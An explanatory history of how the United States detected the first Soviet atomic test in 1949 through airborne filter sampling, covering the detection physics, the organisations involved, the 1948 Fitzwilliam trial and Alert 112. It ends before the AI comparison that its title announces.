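# How the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and whether AI development gives off anything comparable

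## The first Soviet bomb and the American decision to watch for it

On 29 August 1949, at seven in the morning local time, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on a metal tower in north-eastern Kazakhstan, about 170 kilometres west of the city of Semipalatinsk. The Soviets called the device RDS-1, and American intelligence later named the test Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. The bomb used plutonium and followed an American design supplied by spies, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), which draws on Russian publications of the 1990s. It released about as much energy as 22,000 tons of TNT, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test*, and 455 more tests followed at the same site. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* reports that the organisers brought the explosion forward by an hour because of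 bad weather.

The Soviet government did not announce the test. The public learned of it on 23 September, when President Harry Truman said that the United States had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the USSR (Truman Library, 1949). He did not explain how his government knew. According to Time's *Atomic Age The Other Bomb*, the Soviet government kept silent for more than a day. Its news agency, Tass, then suggested that foreigners had perhaps noticed the blasting for new canals, mines, roads and power stations. Tass added that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had said in 1947 that the country had mastered the secret of atomic energy.

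Soviet leaders wanted to keep their bomb secret because news of it would give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons programme, as Burr (2009) explains in his introduction to declassified documents on the case. They were badly placed for an arms race, since even at the end of 1951 they had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

The Soviets had tried hard to keep the project secret. Government decrees that ordered parts from factories used code numbers instead of the parts' names, Shamberg writes, and officials wrote words such as "plutonium" into the text by hand. People who worked on one component did not know what the group next door was making. These controls on documents and people had no effect on the radioactive dust that the explosion sent into the upper air, and five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected some of it.

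### Fission, half-lives and counts per minute

Understanding what the plane caught requires a little physics. Every atom has a nucleus made of protons and neutrons, and the number of protons determines which element it is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Physicists label each isotope by its total number of protons and neutrons. Plutonium-239, the material in the Soviet bomb, has 94 protons and 145 neutrons.

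Some very heavy nuclei can split when a neutron hits them, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. Each nucleus that splits normally leaves two smaller ones. Physicists call these smaller nuclei, and the radioactive atoms they decay into, fission products. Plutonium nuclei do not always split in the same way, so a single explosion produces some three hundred isotopes of about three dozen elements, including barium, cerium and zirconium.

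Most of these isotopes are unstable. Sooner or later the nucleus throws out a fast electron, often with a burst of gamma radiation (a penetrating relative of X-rays), and becomes the nucleus of another element. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay in this way, but a large number of atoms decays very regularly. The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half of its atoms decay. If a sample starts with N₀ atoms of an isotope whose half-life is T, then after a time t the number left is

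N = N₀ × (1/2)^(t/T)

Fission produces both cerium-141, which has a half-life of about 33 days, and cerium-144, which has a half-life of about 285 days. Some 65 days after an explosion, only a quarter of the cerium-141 remains, but about 85 per cent of the cerium-144 does. Because the ratio between them changes at a known rate, a chemist who knows the initial ratio and measures the current one can work out roughly when the fission happened. Heat, pressure and chemical treatment make practically no difference to a half-life, so a government could not falsify the date by slowing the decay down or speeding it up.

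The Americans used Geiger counters to measure the radioactivity of their samples. A Geiger counter contains a gas-filled tube under high voltage. When radiation passes through the tube, the gas briefly conducts electricity and the electronics register a pulse. The Americans judged their samples by the number of pulses each minute, or counts per minute. This number is lower than the actual number of decays per minute because much of the radiation misses the tube.

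A counter also responds to cosmic rays and to the natural radioactivity of rock and air, so a count means little until somebody knows the normal background. In early 1948, Navy scientists placed a large detector on a laboratory roof in Washington and found that the reading went up whenever it rained, because the rain carried down natural radioactivity. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford describe this from their own experience in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*.

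Despite that nuisance, radioactivity can be detected in extremely small amounts of material. The decays per minute in a sample equal 0.693 × N / T, where N is the number of radioactive atoms and T is their half-life in minutes. For cerium-141, a hundred decays per minute require about seven million atoms, which weigh less than two millionths of a billionth of a gram, far too little for any balance to measure.

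### How the watch began

Northrup and Rock's history of the detection, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1966, begins with a letter of September 1946 about watching for foreign atomic tests. Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, asked General Leslie Groves about instruments for monitoring the atmosphere continuously. Groves had run the wartime project that built the American bomb. He did not reply in writing until the end of December. He thought suitable instruments were feasible, but that they and the procedures for using them still needed development, and that a military agency should take charge. On 14 March 1947 Vandenberg invited the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian body running the American nuclear programme, to form a committee.

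None of this amounted to a watch for a Soviet bomb, as Lewis Strauss discovered in April. Strauss, a former banker who had taken up physics while looking for a cheap substitute for radium after both his parents died of cancer, had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* quotes a memorandum from that month in which he proposed "continuous monitoring of the radioactivity in the upper atmosphere" as perhaps the only way to discover another country's test. Strauss had been a wartime aide to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, and Friedman and colleagues write that within a week of his appointment he asked Forrestal whether anyone had taken steps to detect a Soviet bomb from a distance. No one had, but according to Invention & Technology, Forrestal refused to believe this until he had made a few telephone calls.

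How much credit Strauss deserves is open to argument. In November 1947 he told his fellow commissioners that he could find no record of any action on monitoring before the Commission began to press for it that spring, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1947). Vandenberg's letter to Groves shows that others had raised the subject before Strauss, although raising it did not amount to monitoring. Northrup and Rock leave open whether Strauss had prompted the March invitation. These accounts suggest that the intelligence officials had the idea first and that Strauss pushed hardest for action.

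The committee's conclusions went to the Secretary of War on 30 June, in the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947). It set two objectives: to fix the time and place of every large explosion on earth, and to establish beyond doubt whether any of them was atomic. Three methods were to serve these ends:

- Seismic detection picks up the tremor that an explosion sends through the ground.
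- Acoustic detection picks up the pressure wave that it sends through air or water, much of it too low in pitch for human ears.
- Radiological detection collects the radioactive debris, from air or from water, for analysis in a laboratory.

The committee thought a complete network would take about two years to build, but it wanted aircraft to begin collecting air samples immediately. Analysts could tell bomb debris from ordinary radioactivity only if they knew the ordinary level, and further bomb tests, including American ones, might soon change that level. The committee also wanted a single organisation in charge and chose the Army Air Forces, although a civilian agency had some support in the group.

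David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered in July that two years was too long. Strauss meanwhile argued to Forrestal that if neither armed service would take the job, the Commission would do it and would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes and hire pilots. Congress would learn from that request that nobody had been watching. Strauss wrote in his memoirs that Forrestal understood immediately. Forrestal passed the matter to General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff.

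Eisenhower's directive of 16 September 1947 made the commanding general of the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, from collecting samples to distributing the resulting intelligence. Two days later the Army Air Forces became the independent United States Air Force, which kept the task. The programme was now called long-range detection, but Northrup and Rock point out that the directive provided no funds and set no priority. Even so, the US Defense Department traces its present worldwide sensor network to this order (Pellerin, 2011, *Sensor Network Detects Nuclear Blasts Worldwide*).

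Strauss was not satisfied. The Air Force took until 12 November to tell the Commission that it had the job, and two weeks later he complained to his colleagues about a lack of urgency. No single person carried the responsibility without being subject to military rotation, he said, and a large advisory committee only spread the blame for inaction more widely. He drew a parallel with the radar at Pearl Harbor, which had picked up the approaching Japanese aircraft in December 1941 without anyone acting on the reading. (Strauss dated the Air Force's assignment to 5 September. Friedman and colleagues give the 16th, and the later date fits better with the mid-September meeting at which Strauss again pressed Forrestal.)

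### The organisations

The Air Force gave the programme to a secret office called AFOAT-1. Friedman and colleagues date its creation to December 1947, whereas Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, puts it in August 1948. The Air Force seems to have set up the office in late 1947 and given it that name later, and interim surveillance began in August 1948, so both dates can be right. AFOAT-1 collected and evaluated the data from the other participants. Few outsiders knew what it did, and the Air Force did not admit until 1975 that the office's successor ran the detection system.

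AFOAT-1 relied on a private company, Tracerlab of Boston, for the chemistry. Tracerlab had started in March 1946 by making instruments to measure radioactivity, and it employed many veterans of the wartime bomb project. In January 1948 one of its engineers, repairing equipment at an Army laboratory in New Jersey, happened to hear in conversation that the Army was about to buy a large number of radiation instruments for a purpose it would not name. Two of the company's senior men hurried there, guessed the purpose and offered Tracerlab staff to run the equipment. In February Tracerlab became the main contractor for analysing any fission products that the programme recovered.

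Two government laboratories also worked on detection. The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where Friedman and his colleagues worked, had started in the spring of 1947, months before Eisenhower's directive, and came to specialise in extracting fission products from rainwater. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the American bombs, helped Tracerlab improve its methods and later gave an independent opinion on the Soviet debris.

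Several agencies shared the work of the three methods, according to Northrup and Rock. The Air Force's weather planes sampled the air, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian mapping agency, monitored its seismic stations. The Army Signal Corps supplied acoustic readings, and the Navy listened under water and collected rain. The planners called the arrangement an interim research net, and the comprehensive system that the 1947 committee had wanted did not yet exist.

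Burr writes that this provisional net was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. The committee's two years would have run out at the end of that June. The Soviet bomb exploded two months later, when American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for it. If the Air Force had waited until closer to that date, perhaps nobody would have been sampling the air over the North Pacific in September 1949.

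The radioactive debris from Joe-1 was its signature, an observable trace from which an outsider can infer a particular activity. It reached the Americans even though the Soviet state controlled its press, borders and scientists. Why was this signature so hard to hide, and does the development of artificial intelligence, much of which also happens out of public view, leave a similar one?

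## What an atomic explosion releases and how far away it can be caught

How hard the debris is to hide depends partly on how much of it there is, and that follows from the energy of the explosion. A kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, equals 4.184 × 10¹² joules by convention. A plutonium nucleus releases about 180 million electronvolts at the moment it splits, or 2.88 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. (The fission products give off a little more later, as they decay.) The number of fissions in a kiloton is therefore

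4.184 × 10¹² ÷ (2.88 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 1.45 × 10²³

Joe-1 had a yield of 22 kilotons, which means about 3.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei split. Each plutonium-239 nucleus that split absorbed one neutron and released about three, leaving fragments with a combined mass of about 237 protons and neutrons. Across all the fissions, that makes about 1.25 kilograms of fission products. The explosion also carried up the unsplit plutonium and the vaporised remains of the rest of the bomb.

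One isotope is enough to show how radioactive this small mass was. About 5 per cent of plutonium fissions end in barium-140, which has a half-life of 12.75 days, or 1.1 million seconds. The explosion thus made about 1.6 × 10²³ atoms of it, weighing 37 grams. The number of decays per second is 0.693 × N / T, as before but with T in seconds:

0.693 × 1.6 × 10²³ ÷ (1.1 × 10⁶) ≈ 10¹⁷

Matching that rate would take about 2.7 tonnes of radium. The wind then spread these 37 grams across a continent and an ocean, and in 1947 it was far from obvious that anyone could collect enough of them to measure.

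### The dispute over high bursts

Eastman Kodak had already detected debris far from a test by accident. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) describes how the company found stray lines and spots on batches of film soon after the first American bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. Kodak traced the damage to its strawboard packaging, whose makers had used radioactive water from Midwestern rivers.

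That bomb, however, had stood on a tower in the desert, and its fireball had drawn up soil. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, doubted that a bomb exploded high in the air would leave anything to collect. Without soil in the fireball, he thought, the debris particles would be too few and too small. If he was right, the Soviet Union could keep a test secret by dropping the bomb from an aircraft. Gordin writes that most of the specialists made this point against Strauss, arguing that his method would be unreliable and easy to fool.

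In December 1947 an advisory panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that suitable detection techniques and instruments existed, even potentially. Oppenheimer had called the detection programme "nonsense" and thought there was very little chance of collecting fission fragments from a thousand miles away. In early March 1948, Air Force officers and scientists met with leading people from the Atomic Energy Commission, including the physicist Edward Teller. According to Invention & Technology, they agreed that only the seismic method had promise, and only for explosions on the ground.

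Frederick Henriques, Tracerlab's chief scientist, was at the meeting. He kept discussing the problem with some of the Commission's scientists in his hotel room that evening, then sat up most of the night calculating. He concluded that the debris "has got to condense of itself and form particles". A bomb is mostly ordinary metal, and the explosion vaporises all of it. As the fireball cools, the atoms of this vapour collide and stick together in droplets, which then harden. The fission products are a tiny fraction of the vapour and end up inside the droplets. On this reasoning, a bomb needs no soil to make particles that a filter can hold.

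The next day Henriques showed his figures to Teller and to Roderick Spence of Los Alamos, and both thought them promising. Much of this story comes from what Henriques told the anthropologist and physicist Charles Ziegler in 1981, more than thirty years later.

### Operation Fitzwilliam

Calculation alone could not settle how far away an atomic explosion could be detected, but the United States was about to explode three bombs. These tests, called Operation Sandstone, took place in April and May 1948 at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. They were meant to try out new bomb designs, but the Air Force also used them to try out detection methods, in a trial it named Operation Fitzwilliam.

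The preparations were hurried. James Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, had written in December 1947 that the Air Force must try out detection methods at the next Pacific tests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948), the small office in charge spent January and February finding staff, rooms and money. It mostly fitted together what other agencies were already building for their own aims, rather than designing an experiment itself. The plan is dated 20 March, less than four weeks before the first explosion. Tracerlab gave the operators a two-week course on the instruments, which the Air Force admitted was too short.

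The organisers tried nearly everything that anyone had suggested:

- The Army ran a net of six acoustic stations around the northern hemisphere, and the Air Force hung microphones from balloons.
- The Navy and the Coast and Geodetic Survey set up seismographs.
- Other teams measured magnetic disturbances, the electrical conductivity of the air and changes in the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere.
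- Two Army teams, Gordin writes, pointed telescopes at the moon in case it reflected the flash.
- Ships, islands and balloons carried radiation counters.
- B-29 bombers, converted for weather observation, carried filters. They flew 466 sampling sorties and spent 4,944 hours in the air.

All three bombs stood on steel towers about 200 feet (60 metres) high, each weighing roughly 50 tons. The Air Force estimated the yields of the three shots, X-ray, Yoke and Zebra, at 38, 48 and 19 kilotons. Each cloud took about 10 to 15 minutes to reach its full height, which was about 36,000 feet (11 kilometres) for the first two. The wind then carried the debris. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948) compares this with the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, whose dust also travelled great distances in the upper air.

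The filters used to sample these clouds were two sheets of paper, each 8 by 18 inches, mounted on either side of a box under the rear of the aircraft, where a gun turret had been. At cruising speed, the aircraft's motion drew about 450 cubic feet (13 cubic metres) of air a minute through each sheet. The paper came from the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and consisted of asbestos and cellulose fibres on a cotton backing. The organisers chose it as a compromise, because denser paper traps more particles but lets less air through. Its makers had designed it for a much gentler flow, and Tracerlab suspected that small particles would pass through at a bomber's speed. Tests after the operation showed that it had stopped about 85 per cent of particles of the sizes collected.

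(Gordin describes the filters of 1949 as slabs of activated charcoal. The Air Force's reports on the 1948 trial, as well as Northrup and Rock on the 1949 flight, describe paper.)

After a flight, a technician wrapped the sheet around a 19-inch Geiger tube inside a lead cylinder with two-inch walls and read the counts per minute. The lead kept out radiation from other samples nearby.

Most of the aircraft waited in Guam, Kwajalein, Hawaii, Alaska and California. As the first cloud moved east, the Air Force sent some of them on to Panama, Bermuda, the Azores and Tripoli in Libya. They followed debris from the X-ray test as far as Tripoli, more than halfway round the world from Eniwetok. The other methods had much shorter ranges.

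| Method | Greatest range in the trial | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic instruments | 1,000 to 1,700 miles (1,600 to 2,700 km) | Sound travels through the upper air in ways that nobody yet understood well |
| Seismographs | About 500 miles (800 km) | A burst above ground shakes the earth very little |
| Radiation counters on the ground | About 600 miles (1,000 km) | Too little debris came down to ground level farther away |
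| Filters on aircraft | More than halfway round the world | The aircraft had to meet the cloud |

These figures reversed the opinion of the March meeting, which had trusted only the seismographs. The acoustic range also depended on the size of the bomb. According to Gordin, instruments picked up Yoke at 1,700 miles but Zebra, less than half as powerful, at only a thousand. An American plane first met the debris of Joe-1 east of Kamchatka, more than 3,000 miles from the Soviet test site. Sound was still of some use at such distances. Burr quotes a later account by Northrup that a second look at the acoustic records of August 1949 revealed weak signals from Joe-1 at two stations, though by then the analysts knew what to look for.

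The figure for ground counters is open to question. Friedman and colleagues recall that their gamma-ray detectors on a laboratory roof in Washington, some 7,000 miles from Eniwetok, responded to the Sandstone debris. Each detector combined seven large Geiger counters. Its circuit ignored any pulse that two counters registered at the same time, since a cosmic ray usually passes through several counters while a gamma ray usually stops in one. This design made the detectors more sensitive than ordinary instruments. But many of the 75 or so units that the Navy had placed elsewhere gave only marginal readings, so the Air Force's conclusion that ground counters were unsuitable for long-range work seems fair for most sites, though perhaps not all.

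### What the filters held

To find out what form the radioactivity took, Tracerlab's staff laid the papers on photographic film for about a month. Before Sandstone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV*, people had tacitly assumed that fission products would stay in the air as single molecules until they stuck to ordinary dust. Fission products spread over countless dust grains would have darkened the film evenly, but the film showed small, sharp spots. The radioactivity was therefore in a fairly small number of separate particles, each holding an enormous number of fission-product atoms.

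To isolate a particle, the technicians punched out the bit of paper under a spot, spread its fibres on a glass slide, and put a piece of dental X-ray film over the slide to locate the radioactive speck again. Then they searched for it under a microscope. They isolated three hundred particles this way. The particles were between 2 and 45 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) and consisted largely of iron, presumably iron oxide. Nearly all were spheres, the shape a liquid droplet takes before it hardens, as one would expect if they had condensed from vapour as the fireball cooled.

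Henriques had been right about condensation, but the record does not entirely support his memory of how it happened. Although he directed Tracerlab's part of the work, the Air Force called the spots "surprising" and wrote that the general assumption had been the opposite. His overnight calculation may have reached only a few people, or by 1981 he may have remembered it as firmer than it was.

Sandstone included no explosion high in the air, which was the case that had worried Oppenheimer. The Air Force thought that the particles had formed from the bomb and the vaporised part of its steel tower, and a bomb dropped from an aircraft has no tower. Invention & Technology suggests that the metal spheres would stand out even better after a high explosion, because no vaporised soil would be mixed in with them. That is plausible, but the trial could not confirm it. The gap did not matter in 1949,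 because the Soviets also put their first bomb on a tower.

Oppenheimer seems to have changed his mind. Later in 1948 the Air Force asked for money to develop all the detection methods, and a Defense Department committee he chaired reviewed the request. Northrup and Rock report that the committee approved only the work on debris and some studies of how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. It considered acoustic methods too ambiguous by comparison to deserve more effort.

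The size of the particles also determines how long they stay up. A small sphere falling through still air soon reaches a steady speed, which Stokes's law gives as

v = ρ × g × d² / (18 × η)

where ρ is the density of the sphere, g the acceleration due to gravity, d the diameter and η the viscosity of air. The Air Force took the density as 3.6 grams per cubic centimetre. With that figure, a particle 45 microns across falls about 19 kilometres a day, so it comes down from the top of an 11-kilometre cloud in some 14 hours. A particle of 10 microns needs about 12 days for the same fall and one of 5 microns about seven weeks. The square of the diameter in the formula makes the difference. Coarse debris lands near the test site, while fine debris can cross an ocean and remain at the height where aircraft fly. Henriques's particles had to be large enough for a filter to trap but small enough to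 stay in the air, and the range of a few microns satisfies both conditions.

The debris also weakens with age. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner had worked out that the activity A of mixed fission products falls with time t roughly as

A = k / t^1.2

where k is a constant that depends on the amount of material. Each time the age increases sevenfold, the activity drops to about a tenth. Most of the loss comes early, because the short-lived isotopes vanish first: at five days the debris has about one three-hundredth of the activity it had after an hour, but from the fifth day to the tenth it loses only a little more than half of what is left. Technicians followed some of the Sandstone papers for 25,000 hours, nearly three years, and found an exponent closer to 1.0, so the law is only a rough guide.

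### Why only collected debris could prove fission

Besides long range, the 1947 committee wanted proof that an explosion was atomic, which most of the methods could never supply. An acoustic instrument registers a large release of energy in the air, whatever the cause. Seismographs were worse, because in 1948 nobody could reliably distinguish the tremor of an explosion from a natural earthquake. Ellis Johnson, the physicist who directed the scientific work, put the odds of success at about even.

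Radiation counters detect a more specific signal, but their readings could also be ambiguous because natural background radiation varies. Rock and soil give off radon and thoron, two radioactive gases whose decay products cling to dust, and the filters caught this dust too. Several filter papers showed radioactivity even though they were exposed in places that no bomb debris could have reached. Nearly all of these had been carried low over land and put in the counter within five hours of leaving the aircraft.

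Radioactive material collected on paper, unlike a reading on a dial, can be tested in two ways to tell whether it came from fission or from natural sources. The first is to wait and measure how quickly the radioactivity fades. The decay products of radon lose half their activity in less than an hour. The longest-lived decay product of thoron has a half-life of 10.6 hours, so less than a hundredth of it remains after three days. Barium-140, a fission product, loses only about 15 per cent in that time. The second is to dissolve the material, separate it into its elements and test each for radioactivity. Fission produces radioactive barium and cerium, while natural dust contains no appreciable amount of either. The same separation can later be used to date the explosion.

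Filtering is also far more sensitive than measuring the air directly, because a filter collects the debris from tens of thousands of cubic feet of air in one place, while a counter responds only to the debris near it. The Air Force found that methods of this kind could detect concentrations about a thousand times lower than direct measurement could. Rain also concentrates debris by washing it out of the air, but collecting it requires a tank where the rain falls.

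Another idea was to collect gaseous fission products, especially xenon. Crews brought back 129 tanks of compressed air from flights out of Kwajalein, but the laboratory found only insignificant amounts of radioactive xenon.

### The limits of the trial

The Fitzwilliam crews had help that they would not have when monitoring the Soviet Union. They knew where each bomb would explode, and the task force running the tests told them when, using a prearranged code. Weather officers could then work out where the cloud was going and direct aircraft to it. The Air Force listed a known time and place among the conditions under which the filters had worked, along with a high enough cloud, enough aircraft in the right positions and weather reports along the route.

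The data were also poor in places. The Air Force had some 3,000 filter records but could not draw the daily cloud maps it had hoped to make from them. Most of the crews and technicians had little training. They wrote down wrong times and altitudes, or none, and analysts spent months comparing the flight records with the separate weather logs. They found matching logs for only about two thirds of the flights, and some of the most important flights had no match. Readings from two papers exposed side by side on the same aircraft could differ tenfold because air flowed unevenly through the box, so the analysts used the higher reading in those cases.

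A clerical error could obscure where debris had come from. On 6 May 1948 an aircraft over the Philippines tried to catch the cloud from the X-ray test, which should have arrived there after circling the earth. The flight seemed to have succeeded, because two papers came back radioactive, apparently from 30,000 feet, and air sampled at 10,000 feet seemed clean. Then someone checked the weather log and found that the crew had exposed one paper during the climb from 10,000 feet and the other during the descent. The debris might just as well have come from the low part of the cloud, which had drifted west from Eniwetok without circling the earth.

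Contamination caused more trouble. The bombs went off only 15 days apart, so old debris was still in the air when the next cloud arrived. About four weeks after the tests, papers from routine Guam flights began to pick up genuine fission products from the aircraft themselves, whose skins and filter boxes still carried particles from flights through the fresh clouds.

These faults make the maps of the clouds doubtful, but they do little to weaken the main result. The chemists found fission products on papers exposed far from Eniwetok, which careless record-keeping could not explain. Contaminated aircraft were a possible source, but the Air Force discovered that problem and could test for it.

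### How thin the debris could become

The figures from the trial make it possible to estimate how far the debris of Joe-1 could spread before a filter missed it. By September 1949 a paper that had flown for three hours had to show 50 counts per minute to raise an alert. Suppose that only barium-140 contributes, and that it has spread evenly through the air. The reading is then

C = 60 × a × V × f × e

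where C is the counts per minute, a the number of barium decays per second in each cubic metre of air, V the volume of air that has passed through the paper, f the fraction of the debris that the paper holds back, and e the fraction of decays that the Geiger tube registers. In three hours 81,000 cubic feet pass through, so V is about 2,300 cubic metres, and f is 0.85.

We have to assume a value for e. When a sheet is wrapped around a tube, about half of the electrons fly outwards and miss the tube, and the glass stops some of the rest. Assuming that the tube counts one decay in five, or e = 0.2, seems cautious. Setting C to 50 and solving for a gives about 0.0021 decays per second in each cubic metre, or one decay every eight minutes.

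On 3 September the debris was five days old. About 76 per cent of the barium-140 was left, and it was decaying 7.6 × 10¹⁶ times a second. The volume of air that this could bring up to the threshold is

7.6 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 0.0021 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁹ cubic metres

The lowest 10 kilometres of air over the northern hemisphere have a volume of about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. The barium could have spread through fourteen times that volume and still have set off the alert. If the tube had registered only one decay in twenty, the barium could still have spread through more than three times that volume. Counting the other fission products would raise these figures considerably, since barium-140 accounts for only a few per cent of the activity of five-day-old debris.

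In practice, much of the debris never gets that far. When a bomb explodes on a low tower, the fireball takes up soil and steel, forming coarse particles that fall out within hours. Rain removes more. Nobody could have known in advance how much debris from a Soviet test would be lost, but the rest could still have been detectable after a very large loss. If 99 per cent of the barium had come down early, the remainder could still have filled 3.6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres at the detection threshold. That is 24 times the volume of a cloud 5,000 kilometres long, 1,000 kilometres wide and 3 kilometres deep.

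An estimate from September 1949 suggests that the losses were heavy. Gordin writes that on the 10th the Americans warned the British that an air mass with roughly 0.25 decays per minute per cubic foot was about to pass north of Scotland. In a cloud of the size just described, barium-140 alone would have produced about 6 decays per minute per cubic foot if no debris had been lost. The real cloud must have been much larger or have lost most of its debris, and probably both. Even so, on the same assumptions, a filter exposed to that air for three hours would have collected enough debris to give about 3,400 counts per minute, nearly seventy times the threshold.

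The uneven spread of debris was a bigger difficulty than sensitivity. The calculation assumes an even spread, but the Sandstone clouds stretched into thin, nearly horizontal layers with dense cores. South of Hawaii, one aircraft exposed a pair of papers while climbing through the Zebra cloud from about 21,000 to 30,000 feet, and both came back highly radioactive. The papers it exposed in level flight just before and just after the climb caught nothing.

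## The surveillance flights and Alert 112

Because a single aircraft could easily miss the thin layers of debris, the Air Force needed regular flights across the path that debris from the Soviet Union was likely to take. Three squadrons of B-29s converted for weather observation already made such flights, on long routes over the North Pacific and the Arctic, to measure wind, temperature and pressure. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Research and Development Board, which controlled the armed services' research budgets, formally approved a plan on 29 October 1948 to use these aircraft to detect debris as well.

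The Weather Bureau, the civilian forecasting service, had worked out where to look for debris. In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview of Lester Machta* (1993), Machta, the meteorologist in charge, explains that winds over the Soviet Union blow mostly from west to east, so his group expected debris to leave over the east coast of Asia. A weather route called Loon Charlie, between Alaska and Japan, already crossed that path.

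From April 1949, Invention & Technology reports, the 375th Weather Reconnaissance Squadron flew two missions a day from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. One aircraft went to the North Pole and back. The other flew to Yokota, near Tokyo, and returned the next day. The whole network needed six or seven long flights every 48 hours, according to Northrup and Rock, and employed about 1,300 people directly or in support. Many of them were in the continental United States, ready to send up extra aircraft after an alert. (Gordin at one point dates the daily flights to the spring of 1947, but he also gives April 1949 as the start of the programme, and only the later date fits the other accounts.)

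The debris of Joe-1 travelled roughly a thousand kilometres a day, so a cloud a thousand kilometres from front to back would take about a day to cross a flight route. A daily flight therefore had a good chance of meeting it if the aircraft was at the right height.

Northrup and Rock write that nobody had told the crews the secret purpose of the papers in the sampler, which the crews called the "bug-catcher". They knew only that every three hours they had to depressurize the aircraft and put in a fresh sheet. The air outside could be as cold as −60 °F (−51 °C).

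### The threshold and the false alarms

Natural dust made every filter paper slightly radioactive, so the Air Force had to choose a reading above which it would investigate. If this threshold was too high, the Air Force might ignore a real test, but if it was too low, its chemists would spend their time on natural dust.

After the 1948 trial, it chose 100 counts per minute for filter papers from aircraft. It lowered this to 50 on 1 August 1949, four weeks before Joe-1. Northrup and Rock attribute the change to the experience the staff had gained by then, and Gordin gives the same figures and date.

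By the beginning of September, the network had produced 111 alerts, about two a week if the count began with interim surveillance in August 1948, or about five a week if it began with the routine flights of April 1949. Northrup and Rock attribute them to volcanic explosions, earthquakes and ordinary variations in natural radioactivity. They do not explain how earthquakes would cause alerts, but perhaps the analysts thought that moving ground had released radon from the rock. Some of the early confusion came from aircraft still contaminated by the American tests. The Navy scientists also remember an alert from William Urry, AFOAT-1's technical director, in mid-August 1949, after which their own stations found no debris.

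People can start to ignore alarms after a long series of false ones. AFOAT-1 tried to prevent this by treating every alert as a possible Soviet test until it found another explanation. The false alarms also gave Tracerlab's chemists practice on real samples.

### The fight over money

AFOAT-1 spent much of its first year arguing for its budget. The detection work at the 1948 tests had run on money left over from the wartime bomb project, which the Atomic Energy Commission lent with Strauss's help, and on advances from other agencies. In August 1948 the office asked for a research programme of its own. Northrup and Rock report that it requested $30 million for fiscal year 1949, which ended the following June. The Research and Development Board's side cut this first to $12 million and then to $6 million.

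Other accounts give different sums. Friedman and his Navy colleagues recall that AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million to fly filters on B-29s, while the Navy asked for $80,000 to collect rain. Gordin puts the cost of the Navy project at $150,000, a little over a tenth of the cost of the Air Force operation, which would mean the Air Force operation cost only about $1.4 million. The large figures are probably requests for a whole research programme, including the acoustic work that Oppenheimer's committee refused to support. Gordin's ratio may cover only the extra cost of sampling from aircraft that were flying anyway. If so, the Navy scientists' comparison makes the flights look much more expensive than they were.

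In March 1949 Vandenberg, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for support. They sent a memorandum, but the Research and Development Board found it too vague to act on and appointed a panel of consultants to study the programme for several months. Meanwhile the board's atomic energy committee said, over the Air Force's dissent, that the country could spend the money better elsewhere.

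The committee had some grounds for its position. Official estimates put the first Soviet bomb four years away, and the one method that had worked at long range was already in use. But the estimates were uncertain, and the money saved on detection would have done little to make up for an error in them.

### Saturday 3 September to Friday 16 September

On Saturday 3 September, Lieutenant Robert Johnson flew a B-29 at 18,000 feet (5,500 metres) from Misawa, in northern Japan, to Eielson. His crew changed the papers as usual. In Alaska, a technician measured 85 counts per minute from a paper that had been exposed for three hours. The report reached AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington shortly after dinner that evening and became Alert 112. Almost immediately, a second paper from the same aircraft gave 153 counts per minute.

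The lower threshold may have mattered less than it first seems. Gordin points out that 85 counts would not have raised an alert before August. The second paper, however, exceeded even the old threshold, so the same flight would probably have attracted attention anyway. (Invention & Technology writes that the sample was four times as radioactive as the alert level. The two readings were in fact 1.7 and 3.1 times that level.)

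AFOAT-1 sent the second paper to Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California, a journey of about three days. The Alaskan station kept the first one and measured it again and again to see how quickly its radioactivity faded. This alone could rule out several explanations. A paper that starts at 85 counts per minute above background should behave roughly as follows, depending on what it holds:

| Source of the radioactivity | First reading | After one day | After two days |
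|---|---|---|---|
| Decay products of radon | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay products of thoron | 85 | 18 | 4 |
| Bomb debris five days old | 85 | 68 | 57 |
| Debris from the American tests of 1948 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The figures for bomb debris are approximate because they come from the rough 1.2-power law, but the differences are large compared with the random error of counting. Ten minutes at 85 counts per minute gives 850 counts, and chance typically shifts such a total by about its square root, here 29 counts, or 3 per cent. A real filter paper holds natural radioactive dust as well as any debris, but the natural radioactivity decays first, so any debris becomes easier to identify with time.

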